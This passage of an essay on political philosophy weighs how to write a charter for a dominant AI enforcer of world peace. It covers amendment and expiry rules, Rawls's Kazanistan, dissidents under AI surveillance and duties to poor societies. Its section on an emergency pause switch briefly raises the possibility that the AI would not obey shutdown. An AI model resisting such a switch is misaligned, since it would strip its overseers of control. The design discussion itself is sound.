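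If only the five powers can amend the charter, its flaws are easier to correct, but a few governments could also capture it. Suppose an amendment would exempt the five powers' own armies from the ban on invasion. If each power has a 90% chance of agreeing, the amendment passes about 59% of the time, whatever the other 188 states think. Requiring all 193 states to agree would almost certainly stop it, but would also stop most useful corrections and so risk locking in the charter's flaws.

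Requiring approval from all five powers and two-thirds of all states would prevent this kind of capture without adding much lock-in. The correction would still pass about 59% of the time, since the other states would almost certainly supply the votes. The exemption would need 124 votes from the 188 other states, but if each had a 20% chance of supporting it, the five powers could expect only about 38. This rule is close to the UN Charter's rule for amendments and has the same weakness, which is that one great power can block any change. If approval from four of the five were enough, the correction's chance of passing would rise to about 92%, but a power that feared being overruled by the other four might never join.

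A great power that likes the existing charter has another advantage, because the old rules stay in force when talks about an amendment fail. Whoever does best under those rules can therefore wait. The comment about war as a last resort also applies to retiring the AI, because what each government would demand in return for its consent would depend on how well it did while the AI stayed.

Waiting could be especially harmful when technology is changing rapidly. Bostrom and colleagues want constitutional changes to be possible much faster than governments usually negotiate and ratify treaties, but *A night-watchman ASI* proposes making amendment difficult. A charter could partly satisfy both by making the AI's powers easy to narrow and hard to widen. That would not help if the urgent problem were a new weapon that the charter had failed to ban.

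### Expiry dates and the off switch

Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next, and proposed in 1789 that every constitution expire after 19 years. An expiry date would make lock-in much less likely, because those who wanted to keep the enforcer would have to win agreement to renew it. But it would also make the order harder to keep. If renewal needed all five great powers and each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the order would end about 41% of the time, even though each of them probably wanted to keep it.

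Any government could then threaten to let the order lapse unless it received a concession. As the date approached, other governments would start to rearm in case it lapsed, and some might secretly prepare to build a rival AI. It would be safer if a failed renewal only reduced the AI's duties to a small core, such as stopping invasions and weapons of mass destruction. This core would have no expiry date, so some lock-in would remain.

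An expiry date can be removed, as happened with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely in return for promises that included progress on disarmament. Countries without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear powers broke those promises. The members still meet every five years to review it, but several conferences have ended without an agreed text.

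A scheduled review is safer than an expiry date, but it may achieve nothing. The UN Charter provided for members to consider a general review after ten years. In 1955 the General Assembly agreed to hold one at a suitable time, but never did. A review would have more effect if an independent body had to publish the AI's errors beforehand and governments then had to vote on specific corrections.

An emergency switch must work without waiting for a review, but an aggressor must not be able to use it alone. Suppose any one of five powers could pause the AI, and each had a 5% chance in a given year of wanting to do so for a bad reason, such as a planned invasion. The chance of at least one bad-faith pause would be about 23% a year. If two powers had to act together, the chance would fall to about 2%, though it would be higher if allies planned an attack together. Two governments acting in good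 faith could still stop a malfunctioning AI. The founders would also have to decide who would keep the peace during a pause, which is a reason to let countries keep some defences. All this assumes that the AI would obey the switch, which its charter can require but cannot guarantee.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

By late 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, but they had not agreed on any rules that an AI would enforce. In September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents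 (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he believes the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

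This understanding is vague, but it conflicts with the idea of an AI that disarms invaders on its own authority. Requiring a person to approve each major operation would remove the conflict, but the charter would then have to specify whose approval counted. If both governments had to approve, each could veto protection of the other's victims. Trump also told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA.

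On 29 September, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed Washington's other new agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The one-page accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the whole. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

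The accord barely addresses the four powers that a charter would have to assign. It creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so nobody has the authority to interpret it for all six companies. The companies will meet to develop standards, which may later become law. Until then, any of them can stop complying without breaking the law. Washington and Beijing's plan to exchange testing methods is a more useful first step toward an AI enforcer, because the two governments could not safely build one together until each could check how the other had trained it.

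## What happens to dissidents and minorities in illiberal societies that are left alone?

A charter that governments with very different values could all sign would not let its enforcer intervene in most of what they do to their own people. Many people would welcome this, because they want to keep their religion and customs. But someone whose government treats her as a lesser member of society would live under the strongest power in history and get no help from it. Rawls used an imaginary country to try to show that her position could be acceptable.

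### Life in Kazanistan

In §9.3 of *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls describes Kazanistan, an idealised Muslim country that meets his criteria for decency. Islam is the favoured religion, and only Muslims can hold the higher political and judicial offices. Followers of other religions may worship without fear and keep most other civic rights, and the government encourages their cultural life. Many descend from peoples whom Kazanistan conquered long ago. To strengthen the loyalty of these minorities, the government lets them serve in the armed forces, including as senior commanders. The rulers do not want an empire, partly because their theologians interpret jihad as a spiritual and moral duty. Rawls cites as a precedent the Ottoman Empire, which tolerated Jews and Christians and even invited them to its capital.

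The country does not give each citizen an equal vote. Its rulers consult people through groups, and the consultation follows six guidelines:

1. The rulers consult every group.
2. Every member of the people belongs to a group.
3. The body that represents a group includes at least some of the group's own members, who know and share its fundamental interests.
4. The rulers make the final decision, but they must weigh the views of each body, and officials must justify the decision if called upon.
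5. The decision follows the country's special priorities, such as being a decent Muslim people that respects its religious minorities.
6. These priorities fit into an overall scheme of cooperation whose terms are explicit.

One of Rawls's reasons for consulting groups comes from Hegel, who thought that individual voters tend to focus on their private economic concerns, while people who speak for a group consider wider interests.

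Rulers could consult everybody and then ignore them. Rawls notes that Muslim rulers have often used consultation to obtain pledges of loyalty or to find out how strong the opposition was. He therefore requires that when representatives raise objections in assemblies, officials respond to the substance without dismissing the critics as incompetent. Critics who are still dissatisfied may protest again if they explain why, and officials must then give a fuller reply. In Kazanistan, such dissent has led to important reforms in the rights and role of women, because judges agreed that existing norms did not fit the society's own idea of justice. Where women or others have long suffered abuse that violates their human rights, Rawls suggests choosing most of their representatives from among the victims.

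All this dissent has to stay within the society's basic idea of justice. Jenkins (2005), in *Being Liberal Abroad*, defends Rawls's argument for toleration and compares a women's group in Kazanistan to the Muslim Women's League, an American organisation that argues for equality from Islamic sources. But she acknowledges that anyone who rejects the society's idea of justice can only emigrate. A woman who argues that the Quran supports equal inheritance would get an answer, while a neighbour who thinks no religion should shape the law would get help moving abroad. Rawls considers this help essential because religious freedom in such a society may be unequal.

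### Is Kazanistan good enough?

The guidelines have gaps even as written. Only some of a group's representatives have to be members of the group, so most of the representatives for women could be men. The guidelines also require everyone to belong to a group, but someone who has left her religion may have no group that wants her.

In "Women and the Law of Peoples" (2002), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that Rawls makes a woman's claims depend on where a border happens to run. Suppose a religious community bars women from public office. If it is a province of a liberal democracy, the constitution forbids the rule. If it has its own state and honours the basic rights, Rawls requires other peoples to respect it as an equal, even though the women have the same interests in both cases. Nussbaum thinks liberals can avoid this result by separating justification from implementation. They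 can hold that equal rights are justified everywhere and still decide not to impose them by force.

Her distinction makes a minimal order easier to defend than Rawls's theory is. An enforcer only implements rules, so governments could leave sex equality out of its charter without conceding that inequality is acceptable. They could still criticise countries that treat the sexes unequally, and refuse them honours.

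Kok-Chor Tan, in *Toleration, Diversity, and Global Justice* (2000), argues that liberals who tolerate a decent people fail its dissenting members. Rawls fears that refusing to respect a decent people would wound its members' self-respect. But official respect for a society that bars a Christian from its highest court may wound her self-respect too.

In *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, Tasioulas (2002) objects that Rawls's list of human rights is too short. He also rejects as despairing Rawls's statement that something like Kazanistan is the best we can "realistically—and coherently—hope for". He is right at least about coherence, since we can coherently hope that Kazanistan will one day open its highest offices to everyone.

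Rawls replies that his remarks about such societies are "conceptual", which fairly answers critics who say that no such country exists. But this does not answer Nussbaum or Tan, whose objections would apply to Kazanistan even if it worked exactly as Rawls describes. It also gives little guidance to the founders of an AI enforcer, because their charter would apply to real governments from the first day.

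### How near do real states come?

V-Dem, a research project in Gothenburg, asks thousands of scholars and country experts to score governments. Using its data, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living in the autocracies. *Freedom in the World 2026* (Freedom House, 2026) scores 195 countries and 13 territories on 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties. It rates 67 of them Not Free and 52 Partly Free, according to Democracy Without Borders (2026).

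Neither project measures decency, but two of V-Dem's indices roughly measure parts of it. The "liberal component" covers the rule of law, civil liberties, and whether courts and legislatures can restrain the executive. The "deliberative component" covers whether leaders give public reasons, consult widely and respect counterarguments. Both run from 0 to 1. If a country needs at least 0.7 on each to be a candidate for decency, four of the 92 autocracies qualify.

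| Country | Liberal component | Deliberative component | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.77 | 0.75 | Can detain people without trial; has banned the Jehovah's Witnesses since 1972 |
| Jordan | 0.76 | 0.74 | Weak courts and arrests of critics |
| Morocco | 0.72 | 0.81 | Has occupied most of Western Sahara for decades |
| Zambia | 0.71 | 0.81 | May really be a democracy, given the margin of error |

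Lowering the threshold to 0.6 adds Sierra Leone and Tanzania. Tanzania's security forces reportedly killed hundreds of people after an election in October 2025, so a good score is weak evidence that a society is decent.

Jordan is another example. Freedom House's *Jordan* (2026) describes a judicial system that lacks independence and often fails to ensure due process. ACHRS, a human rights centre in Amman, reports that in 2025 the government banned the Muslim Brotherhood and temporarily detained an elected member of parliament, who still faces prosecution. AmmanNet's *Freedom House's Misguided Democracy Rating for Jordan*, an opinion article, adds that Jordan blocked 12 news outlets that year and kept detaining activists who criticised its policy on Gaza. Rawls would expect the government to answer these critics.

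Oman is more like Kazanistan in that it is a Muslim monarchy that lets religious minorities worship and often mediates between hostile governments. But it scores only 0.21 on the deliberative component, and Freedom House's *Oman* (2026) reports criminal penalties for criticism and dissent. Kuwait, another Gulf monarchy, had a lively elected parliament until its ruler dissolved it in 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution. A ruler has no real duty to consult if he can end consultation whenever it becomes inconvenient.

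The protections that would make a society decent have also weakened in many places. Nord and colleagues find that, over the ten years to 2025, freedom from torture declined substantially in 33 countries and the range of consultation in 37. Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline* (2026) lists due process among the three freedoms that have deteriorated most over two decades. In a commentary published with the V-Dem report, four of V-Dem's principal investigators caution against exaggerating such trends, because 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in their overall liberal democracy score between 2024 and 2025. They also call the lines between regime types arbitrary, and the 0.7 threshold used here is arbitrary too.

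Even by a generous standard, very few nonliberal governments come close to Kazanistan. So Rawls's argument for treating decent peoples as equals would cover only a small share of the societies that an enforcer with a minimal charter would leave alone.

### Is it enough that people can leave?

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would tolerate far more than Rawls does. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a free society as many communities with no common idea of justice imposed on them. A community may be as illiberal as it likes, provided it does not stop its members from leaving. He accepts that some communities would keep children out of school or refuse them medical treatment. People disagree deeply about justice, he argues, and a central authority that could correct every community could also impose its own mistakes on all of them. This is a strong argument against giving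 a dominant AI a long list of rights to enforce, since no community would be beyond its reach.

Kukathas thinks people can be free to leave even if they would lose a great deal by leaving. Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, replied in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002) that those with the strongest reasons to leave are often the least able to. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than their brothers and marry young. By the time a woman could decide to go, she may have several children and no way to earn a living. She may also have learned from childhood that a good woman would never consider leaving. Okin adds that people who cannot credibly threaten to leave have less influence if they stay. And a woman who loves her religion may reasonably ask why she should give it up to be treated as an equal.

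Okin is more convincing about how people actually live. Kukathas's worry about central power is still a reason to choose protections carefully, but a right to leave, on its own, protects very few people. To leave, a person has to know that other ways of life exist and that somebody would take her in, and a government that blocks foreign news can keep her from learning either. She also needs money for the journey and for the months before she finds work, so the poorest often cannot leave.

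A woman who wants to leave also needs papers. Since July 2025, migrant workers in Kuwait have needed their employers' permission to travel abroad, according to Freedom House (2026). Until 2019, a Saudi woman could not get a passport without a male guardian's consent. Family ties can be a greater obstacle than papers. If the law gives custody to the father, she may have to leave her children behind, and a vindictive government may punish her parents after she has gone.

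A dissident can emigrate only if some country admits her. Rawls anticipates the objection that a right to emigrate is pointless without a right to be accepted somewhere. He replies that many rights are like this, including the right to marry, since "it takes two to make good on these rights". But a dissident whom no country admits may spend her life in prison, which is much worse than being unmarried. Rawls also lets peoples limit immigration, and expects its main causes, such as persecution and famine, to disappear in a world of liberal and decent peoples. Even in that world, the people he advises to emigrate because they reject their society's idea of justice would need somewhere to go.

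In practice, resettlement places are scarce. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, counted 42.7 million refugees at the end of 2024. Governments resettled about 189,000 that year, fewer than one in 200. UNHCR estimated that 2.5 million refugees would need resettlement in 2026, and resettling them all at the 2024 rate would take about 13 years. The United States took more than half of those resettled in 2024, but it capped refugee admissions at 7,500 for the year beginning in October 2025.

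Leaving may not be a remedy for a whole minority. More than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim people, fled Myanmar in 2017 when its army attacked their villages. Most are still in camps in Bangladesh. The army wanted them gone, yet an enforcer that protected only the right to leave would have to count their escape as a success.

### What a dominant AI would change for them

Ordinary AI already helps governments control their people. For "AI-tocracy" (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. After unrest in an area, the local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras. To test whether the purchases worked, the economists looked at the effect of weather that makes protest more likely. Such weather led to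 less unrest in places that had already bought more of this AI.

The evidence on protest is indirect, and local officials may have done other things at the same time. The study also found a reason for the technology to keep improving. Companies that won these contracts produced about 49% more software in the following two years, including products for private customers. In later work, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. They did not find this pattern for AI from the United States.

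Language models could let governments monitor what people write as well as recognize their faces. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers to watch 16 million people, and some informers were lazy or had doubts. A model could read every message in a country with hardly any staff. It could also help a government predict who is about to travel. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a user with apparent links to the Chinese government. The user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of journeys by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. None of these tools could defeat a dominant AI, so a ban on rival systems would not cover them.

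The enforcer would also cut off help from abroad. In its Nicaragua judgment of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that arming and training the rebels violated the ban on force, and that merely funding them was unlawful intervention but not a use of force. An enforcer that followed this ruling would intercept weapons and might let money through. Under a charter that banned only aggression, it would have stopped the Soviet Union from arming the African National Congress against South Africa's apartheid government, while letting that government keep buying what its police needed.

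A guaranteed peace would also prevent the military failures abroad that bring down some dictatorships. Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost to Britain and gave up power the following year. In 1974 the Greek colonels backed a coup in Cyprus, Turkey invaded the island, and the colonels' regime collapsed within days. An enforcer would have prevented both conflicts, and both regimes might have lasted years longer.

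But most dictatorships do not fall through foreign wars, and foreign force does not reliably free the people they rule. After American troops seized Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in January 2026, his vice-president took over. HeraldNet's *It's a free country* (2026), an article by Freedom House staff, calls the global outlook for democracy highly uncertain even as long-reigning autocrats lose power. Peace could also help dissidents, because their rulers could less plausibly accuse them of serving an enemy about to attack.

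Autocracies have a fairly encouraging record of change from within. Nord and colleagues report that about 70% of those that begin to democratise succeed. But in 2025 only 18 countries were becoming more democratic, and 44 were becoming less so. The success rate also comes from a time when police officers could refuse to fire on a crowd and protesters could plan in secret. If AI makes both impossible while the enforcer keeps out foreign help, a minimal world order would favour whoever already rules.

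### One prisoner under three rules

A schoolteacher belongs to a religious minority in a country with an official religion. She publishes a pamphlet arguing that members of her faith should be able to become judges. A law forbids attacks on the state's religious character, with a maximum sentence of two years for followers of the official religion and six for everyone else. She has a lawyer and a public trial, and nobody tortures her before or after it. The judge, who has to belong to the official religion, explains his verdict in writing and sentences her to six years.

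If the charter bans only aggression, the AI leaves a dissident in prison and would stop a neighbouring country from sending commandos to rescue her. The AI never has to read a court file or decide what each religion deserves, and no government has reason to fear for its constitution. But the dissident loses six years of her life, and other critics learn to keep quiet.

Under Rawls's basic rights, the result depends on how the enforcer interprets "formal equality", which requires courts to treat similar cases alike. On a narrow reading, the judge met this requirement, since he would have given six years to anyone else of her faith. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights supports a broader reading. Article 7 forbids discrimination before the law, and Article 10 entitles everyone "in full equality" to a fair hearing. Rawls accepts both articles. On the broader reading, her longer sentence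 is a violation, but punishing the pamphlet may not be, because freedom of expression is in Article 19, which Rawls leaves out. The government could then comply by giving followers of the official religion six years as well.

Rawls would also object that officials jailed a critic they had a duty to answer. A government that regularly does this fails his standard of decency, and other peoples could stop treating it as an equal. But he reserves force for grave cases, and one unequal sentence is probably not grave enough. So the AI might publish a finding against the government but not force it to release her. This would leave the country free to reform itself, but she would probably serve most of her sentence, and the AI would still have to review trials all over the world.

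If the AI enforces full liberal rights, it orders the government to release a jailed member of a religious minority and repeal the law used to jail her. If the government refuses, the AI unlocks her cell. That alone would not keep her safe, because the next judge will also belong to the official religion, and the legislature can pass a similar law under another name. To protect her reliably, the AI would have to let members of her faith serve as judges, then guarantee a free press and fair elections. She would be free, but no society could remain nonliberal, and the AI would have the final say over every country's constitution. Her community might also suffer if its neighbours blamed it for bringing in the AI.

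A person might refuse to trade places with her under the first two rules. That shows that a minimal order owes her some response, but it does not quite settle what the AI should do, because people in her country who support its institutions would also have to live under whatever the AI imposed.

### Passage, communication and a ban on entrenched rule

Guaranteed passage would help the teacher without changing her country's law. If another country agreed to admit her, the AI would make sure she could reach it, with her children if they wanted to come. To keep murderers from using the guarantee, the charter could borrow the "dual criminality" rule from extradition treaties, so that a government could hold someone only for something that was also a crime in the country admitting them. A liberal country would not punish the teacher for her pamphlet, so she could go, and the AI would not have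 to decide which prisoners were dissidents.

Officials should ask people privately whether they want to leave, since a husband or a government may answer for them. In February 2023, Nicaragua put 222 political prisoners on a plane to Washington and stripped them of their citizenship. Bishop Rolando Álvarez refused to board, and a court sentenced him to 26 years in prison the next day. Passage out of the country would need to include a right to return, or governments could use it to get rid of their critics.

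Even voluntary departures may weaken reform, because the people who leave are often those most willing to protest. But departures can also encourage protest. In 1989, so many East Germans left through Hungary that those who stayed became bolder. The economist Albert Hirschman, who had earlier treated leaving and protesting as alternatives, concluded that in this case they had reinforced each other. The greatest weakness of guaranteed passage is still the shortage of places for people to go. Founders who wrote it into the charter would have to promise a number of places each year, which would be politically harder for them than anything they asked of Kazanistan.

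Protected communication would give everyone a channel that their government could not block or read. It would help dissidents organise and let prisoners' families report abuse. But if the channel were unrestricted, no society could keep out pornography, blasphemy or anything else, and decent peoples would regard that as an attack on their way of life. A narrower channel could connect people only to legal advisers, to officials who arrange passage, and to information about countries willing to admit them. It would do less for political opposition but would be much easier for nonliberal governments to accept. An independent body should run it, because a channel that the enforcer could read would expose dissidents to anyone who gained influence over the enforcer.

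A ban on AI-entrenched rule would do most for people who want to stay. It would try to preserve the ways societies have changed their governments without foreign help. The easiest part to define is a requirement that humans, who can refuse orders, make arrests and control weapons. But the evidence from China suggests that AI can reduce unrest even when human police make every arrest. A wider ban on reading everyone's messages or tracking everyone's movements would address this, but it would restrict tools that democracies use against terrorists. Any such ban would also need inspections.

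It is better to start with passage and a narrow channel, because they require the fewest judgements about a society's institutions. Over a longer period, they would be a poor substitute for the ban. A person who leaves still loses her home, and if nobody can ever change the government, her children and grandchildren who stay will face the same choice.

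## What would the order owe to poor societies?

Many people who leave their countries are escaping poverty, not persecution. A minimal order could stop every war and still leave those countries as poor as before. None of the designs for an AI peacekeeper requires anyone to help poor countries, but the last of Rawls's eight principles requires well-ordered peoples to help burdened societies towards a liberal or decent government. This duty ends once a society has such a government, even if it is still poor.

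### Why the assistance stops

In §15 Rawls distinguishes being burdened from being poor. He conjectures that almost any country could become well-ordered with the resources it has, if people governed it sensibly. He notes that Japan has done well with few resources, while Argentina has had serious difficulties despite having many. In his view, money is often essential but cannot by itself repair an unjust political culture. He cites Amartya Sen's study of four famines, in Bengal, Ethiopia, the Sahel and Bangladesh. In each case, a government that cared for all its people and had a system for feeding those who could not buy food could have avoided famine with the harvest it had.

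The purpose of assistance is to let a society run its own affairs. Rawls compares assistance to the saving that, in his domestic theory, each generation owes the next. People must save until just institutions are secure, and then they may stop.

Rawls defends the stopping point in §16 with two examples. In the first, two countries are equally rich and equally populous. One industrialises and saves more, while the other prefers a leisurely, pastoral life, and some decades later the first is twice as wealthy. In the second example, both countries start with fast-growing populations and treat women justly. Women in one country flourish in politics and business, its population stops growing, and its wealth rises. Women in the other freely hold religious and social values that favour large families, and it ends up half as rich. An egalitarian principle with no stopping point would require taxing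 the richer country in each case for as long as the gap lasted. Rawls thinks such a tax would be unacceptable, because both peoples were free to make their own decisions.

The examples are a good argument against taxing thrifty societies forever. They are less convincing when applied to children, who inherit the results of their grandparents' decisions. Rawls treats a people as a single agent that lasts for generations and must live with its choices, but a child born in the pastoral country did not make those choices.

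### The case for owing more

In *Basic Rights* (1980), the philosopher Henry Shue calls a right basic if people cannot enjoy any other right without it. Subsistence qualifies, because someone who is starving can make little use of a fair trial or freedom of worship. Rawls agrees in a note to §8.2 and includes the means of subsistence in the right to life. Shue thinks this right creates duties not to take away people's means of subsistence, to protect people from others who would, and to provide for those who have none. An enforcer that only stopped invasions and blockades would fulfil part of the duty to protect and none of the duty to provide.

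Some philosophers argue that the poor are owed more than subsistence. Pogge (1999), in *A Global Resources Dividend*, begins with Article 25 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to a standard of living adequate for health and well-being, including housing and medical care. Rawls does not count this right among human rights proper.

Charles Beitz went further in 1979, according to Rawls's summary. He argued that even if countries never traded, those with ample natural resources should share with those that have few, so that each had a fair chance of building just institutions. Once countries trade, they belong to one system of cooperation, and Beitz would apply to it Rawls's own "difference principle", which allows economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest possible benefit to the worst-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International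 Distributive Justice* explains why many readers found Rawls inconsistent here. Rawls thinks nobody deserves to be poorer because of an accident of birth, but the country a person is born in is also an accident.

Rawls replies to Beitz that resources matter much less than political culture. Pogge (1994), in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, had already answered an earlier version of this claim. He grants that many poor countries have corrupt rulers, but points out that foreigners help corrupt them. Rich governments install or prop up the local faction they prefer, and foreign companies bribe officials to accept hazardous waste or buy useless products. So a representative who cared only about just institutions at home would still have a reason to limit inequality between countries. Pogge gives examples of this corruption but does not measure it. His argument is still strong because it accepts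 Rawls's assumption that the parties represent peoples and not persons.

He proposes a tax on countries that extract natural resources or pollute, worth up to 1% of world output. In 1994 that was about $270 billion a year. A charge of $2 on each barrel of oil would have raised a sixth of that and added about five cents to a gallon of petrol. The poorest countries would receive the money by right, without having to adopt a donor's favoured institutions. If a government stole it, the money could go through aid agencies or to another country instead.

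Rawls and the egalitarians are closer on poverty than this dispute suggests. Rawls admits in §16.2 that an egalitarian principle with a target, such as meeting everyone's basic needs, could be much the same as his duty of assistance. They still disagree about large gaps between countries that have all reached the target.

### When one society holds the AI

Two invented countries, Ardia and Belmar, have decent governments, equal populations and an average income of 100. Ardia controls a powerful AI and refuses to sell access to it, although Belmar is willing to pay. Belmar grows at 2% a year. Simulations by RAND, an American research institute, suggest that an economy that adopts AI agents could grow 3.8 percentage points faster, so in this example Ardia grows at 5.8%. The table shows average incomes after thirty years, assuming Belmar spends any money it receives rather than investing it.

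| What Ardia shares | Ardia | Belmar | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 543 | 181 | 3.0 |
| 1% of its income every year | 537 | 187 | 2.9 |
| Full use of the AI after ten years | 543 | 376 | 1.4 |

With no sharing, the gap is larger than in either of Rawls's examples, and Belmar's people did not choose it. They may have worked and saved as much as Ardia's. The usual reason for a stopping point is that free peoples should live with their own decisions, and that reason does not apply here.

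Rawls could reply that Belmar is well-ordered and is no poorer than it would have been without the AI. In §16.1 he says that a people dissatisfied with its wealth can save more or borrow. But saving may not be enough for Belmar, because in most designs the enforcer blocks any AI that might rival it. If the enforcer is Ardia's system or a close relative of it, the order forbids Belmar to build the kind of AI that made Ardia rich. Inspectors might eventually approve a comparable system for Belmar, but until then the order would be partly responsible for the gap in wealth between the two societies.

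Rawls's standards for fair trade and common institutions fit this case better than his duty of assistance. In §4.5 he expects peoples who do not know the size of their own economies to agree on fair standards of trade. He assumes that rich countries will not try to monopolise markets, and says that peoples must correct any unjustified distributive effects of their common institutions. Representatives who did not know whether they spoke for Ardia or Belmar would hardly let the holder keep the AI to itself while an enforcer stopped everyone else from building one. This argument requires fair access to the AI. That requirement would not end once Belmar reached subsistence, but it would not demand equal incomes either, and Belmar could still choose a pastoral life.

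A second argument for sharing starts from Samuel Freeman's defence of Rawls in *Rawls*. Freeman argues that distributive justice applies only within single societies, partly because relations between societies are normally voluntary. Under a dominant AI they would not be voluntary, and the AI would decide whose claims to a mine or an orbit were secure. Freeman's defence would still allow a people to do more for its own members than for foreigners, but it would no longer exempt the common rules from having to be fair to everyone living under them.

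The figures for Ardia and Belmar are illustrative. RAND describes its scenarios as stylised and does not offer them as predictions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14% chance. They thought such progress could greatly increase both growth and inequality of wealth. The third row of the table may be too optimistic. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, assumes in its model that automation pays off only when a machine does a task more cheaply than a person. Where wages are low, that happens later, even if the machines are available. Belmar would also depend on Ardia for a technology that could affect its culture as well as its income.

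### Growing rich without breaking a rule

The gap could become much wider. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy in which AI and robots can do all the work, so output can be spent on making more workers. Growth may then speed up as the economy gets larger. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the economy's size, and output after *t* years is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output and k is a constant. If one country starts twice as large as another, and they initially grow at 4% and 2% a year, the first is six times as large after twenty years. The formula gives the larger country infinite output five years later, so it can describe only a limited period.

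Trade complicates this, because the rest of the world could combine its economies. Forethought concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, but Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar change might take the American share to about 70%. The most serious obstacle is that other countries could copy the leader's technology by taking robots apart, stealing designs or training their models on the leader's. The leader would probably have to make a large, coordinated effort to stop them, and its own companies would want to keep selling abroad. Forethought thinks a group of allies that extended today's export controls on AI chips would be most likely to succeed.

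A charter that banned only aggression would not prevent this, because a leader could do it all without attacking anybody. A government might also want the lead. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and says the administration is laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance".

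### Who would pay, and could anyone make them?

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In one illustration, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If world output were $120 trillion and a company earned $2.4 trillion, it would owe about $250 billion. The promise costs a company little today, when nobody knows who will earn such profits. But a government that ran its own AI, or took over a company's, would have made no such promise.

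More recent proposals rely on governments. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with AI skills, data and computing power. This would support the kind of access that helped Belmar most, but the amount is tiny. The AI 2040 plan is more generous, but it shares wealth only as payment for following the rules, so the great powers might offer less to a country whose cooperation they don't need.

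Payments owed by right, as Pogge proposes, would protect such a country better. He also explains how to collect them without a world government. If a country refused to pay, the others would put duties on trade with it until they had raised what it owed. Most countries export and import between 10% and 50% of their output, so few would gain by refusing to pay 1%. But a country that had outgrown the rest of the world could do without trade, and then only the enforcer could make it pay, unless that country also directed the enforcer.

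Peace could free some of the money. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, and a tenth of that would match the sum Pogge had in mind in 1994, although a dollar buys less now.

### Sunlight that nobody owns

Forethought points out that a temporary lead in AI could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so almost all of it is available only in space. A country that produced 90% of world output because its technology was ahead would lose that share as others caught up. If it had meanwhile taken 90% of the solar system's energy, the others could not close the gap just by matching its technology.

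*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a ban on early claims in space, which would prevent this and also protect today's poor countries, which could not hope to win a race there. The author admits having no detailed account of how parts of space should open to claims over time. Until they opened, no one could use the energy there, including people who need it now.

Pogge's tax suggests a compromise in which a country may use as much of a resource as it likes, but humanity keeps something like a minority stake and receives part of the benefit. If a country captured a millionth of the sun's output, it would have more than a thousand times the energy that reaches the Earth from the sun. A 1% share for everyone else would still be more than ten times the energy that reaches the Earth. That share would end energy poverty without making societies equal, but only if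 somebody built the machinery to deliver it. The founders should set the share before the first launch, while no country has anything in space to lose.

### Is peace without subsistence Rawlsian?

An order that enforced peace but let people starve could not claim Rawls as its model. His short list of basic rights includes subsistence, and one of his eight principles is a duty of assistance, so an order without either would be closer to Nozick's minimal state. Rawls does not say that the body that keeps the peace must also feed people, so a separate fund could do that, provided rich countries could not stop paying whenever they liked. The AI might have to collect from countries that refused to pay, but the order could still be minimal, because each government would decide how to raise its share and would keep its religion and constitution.

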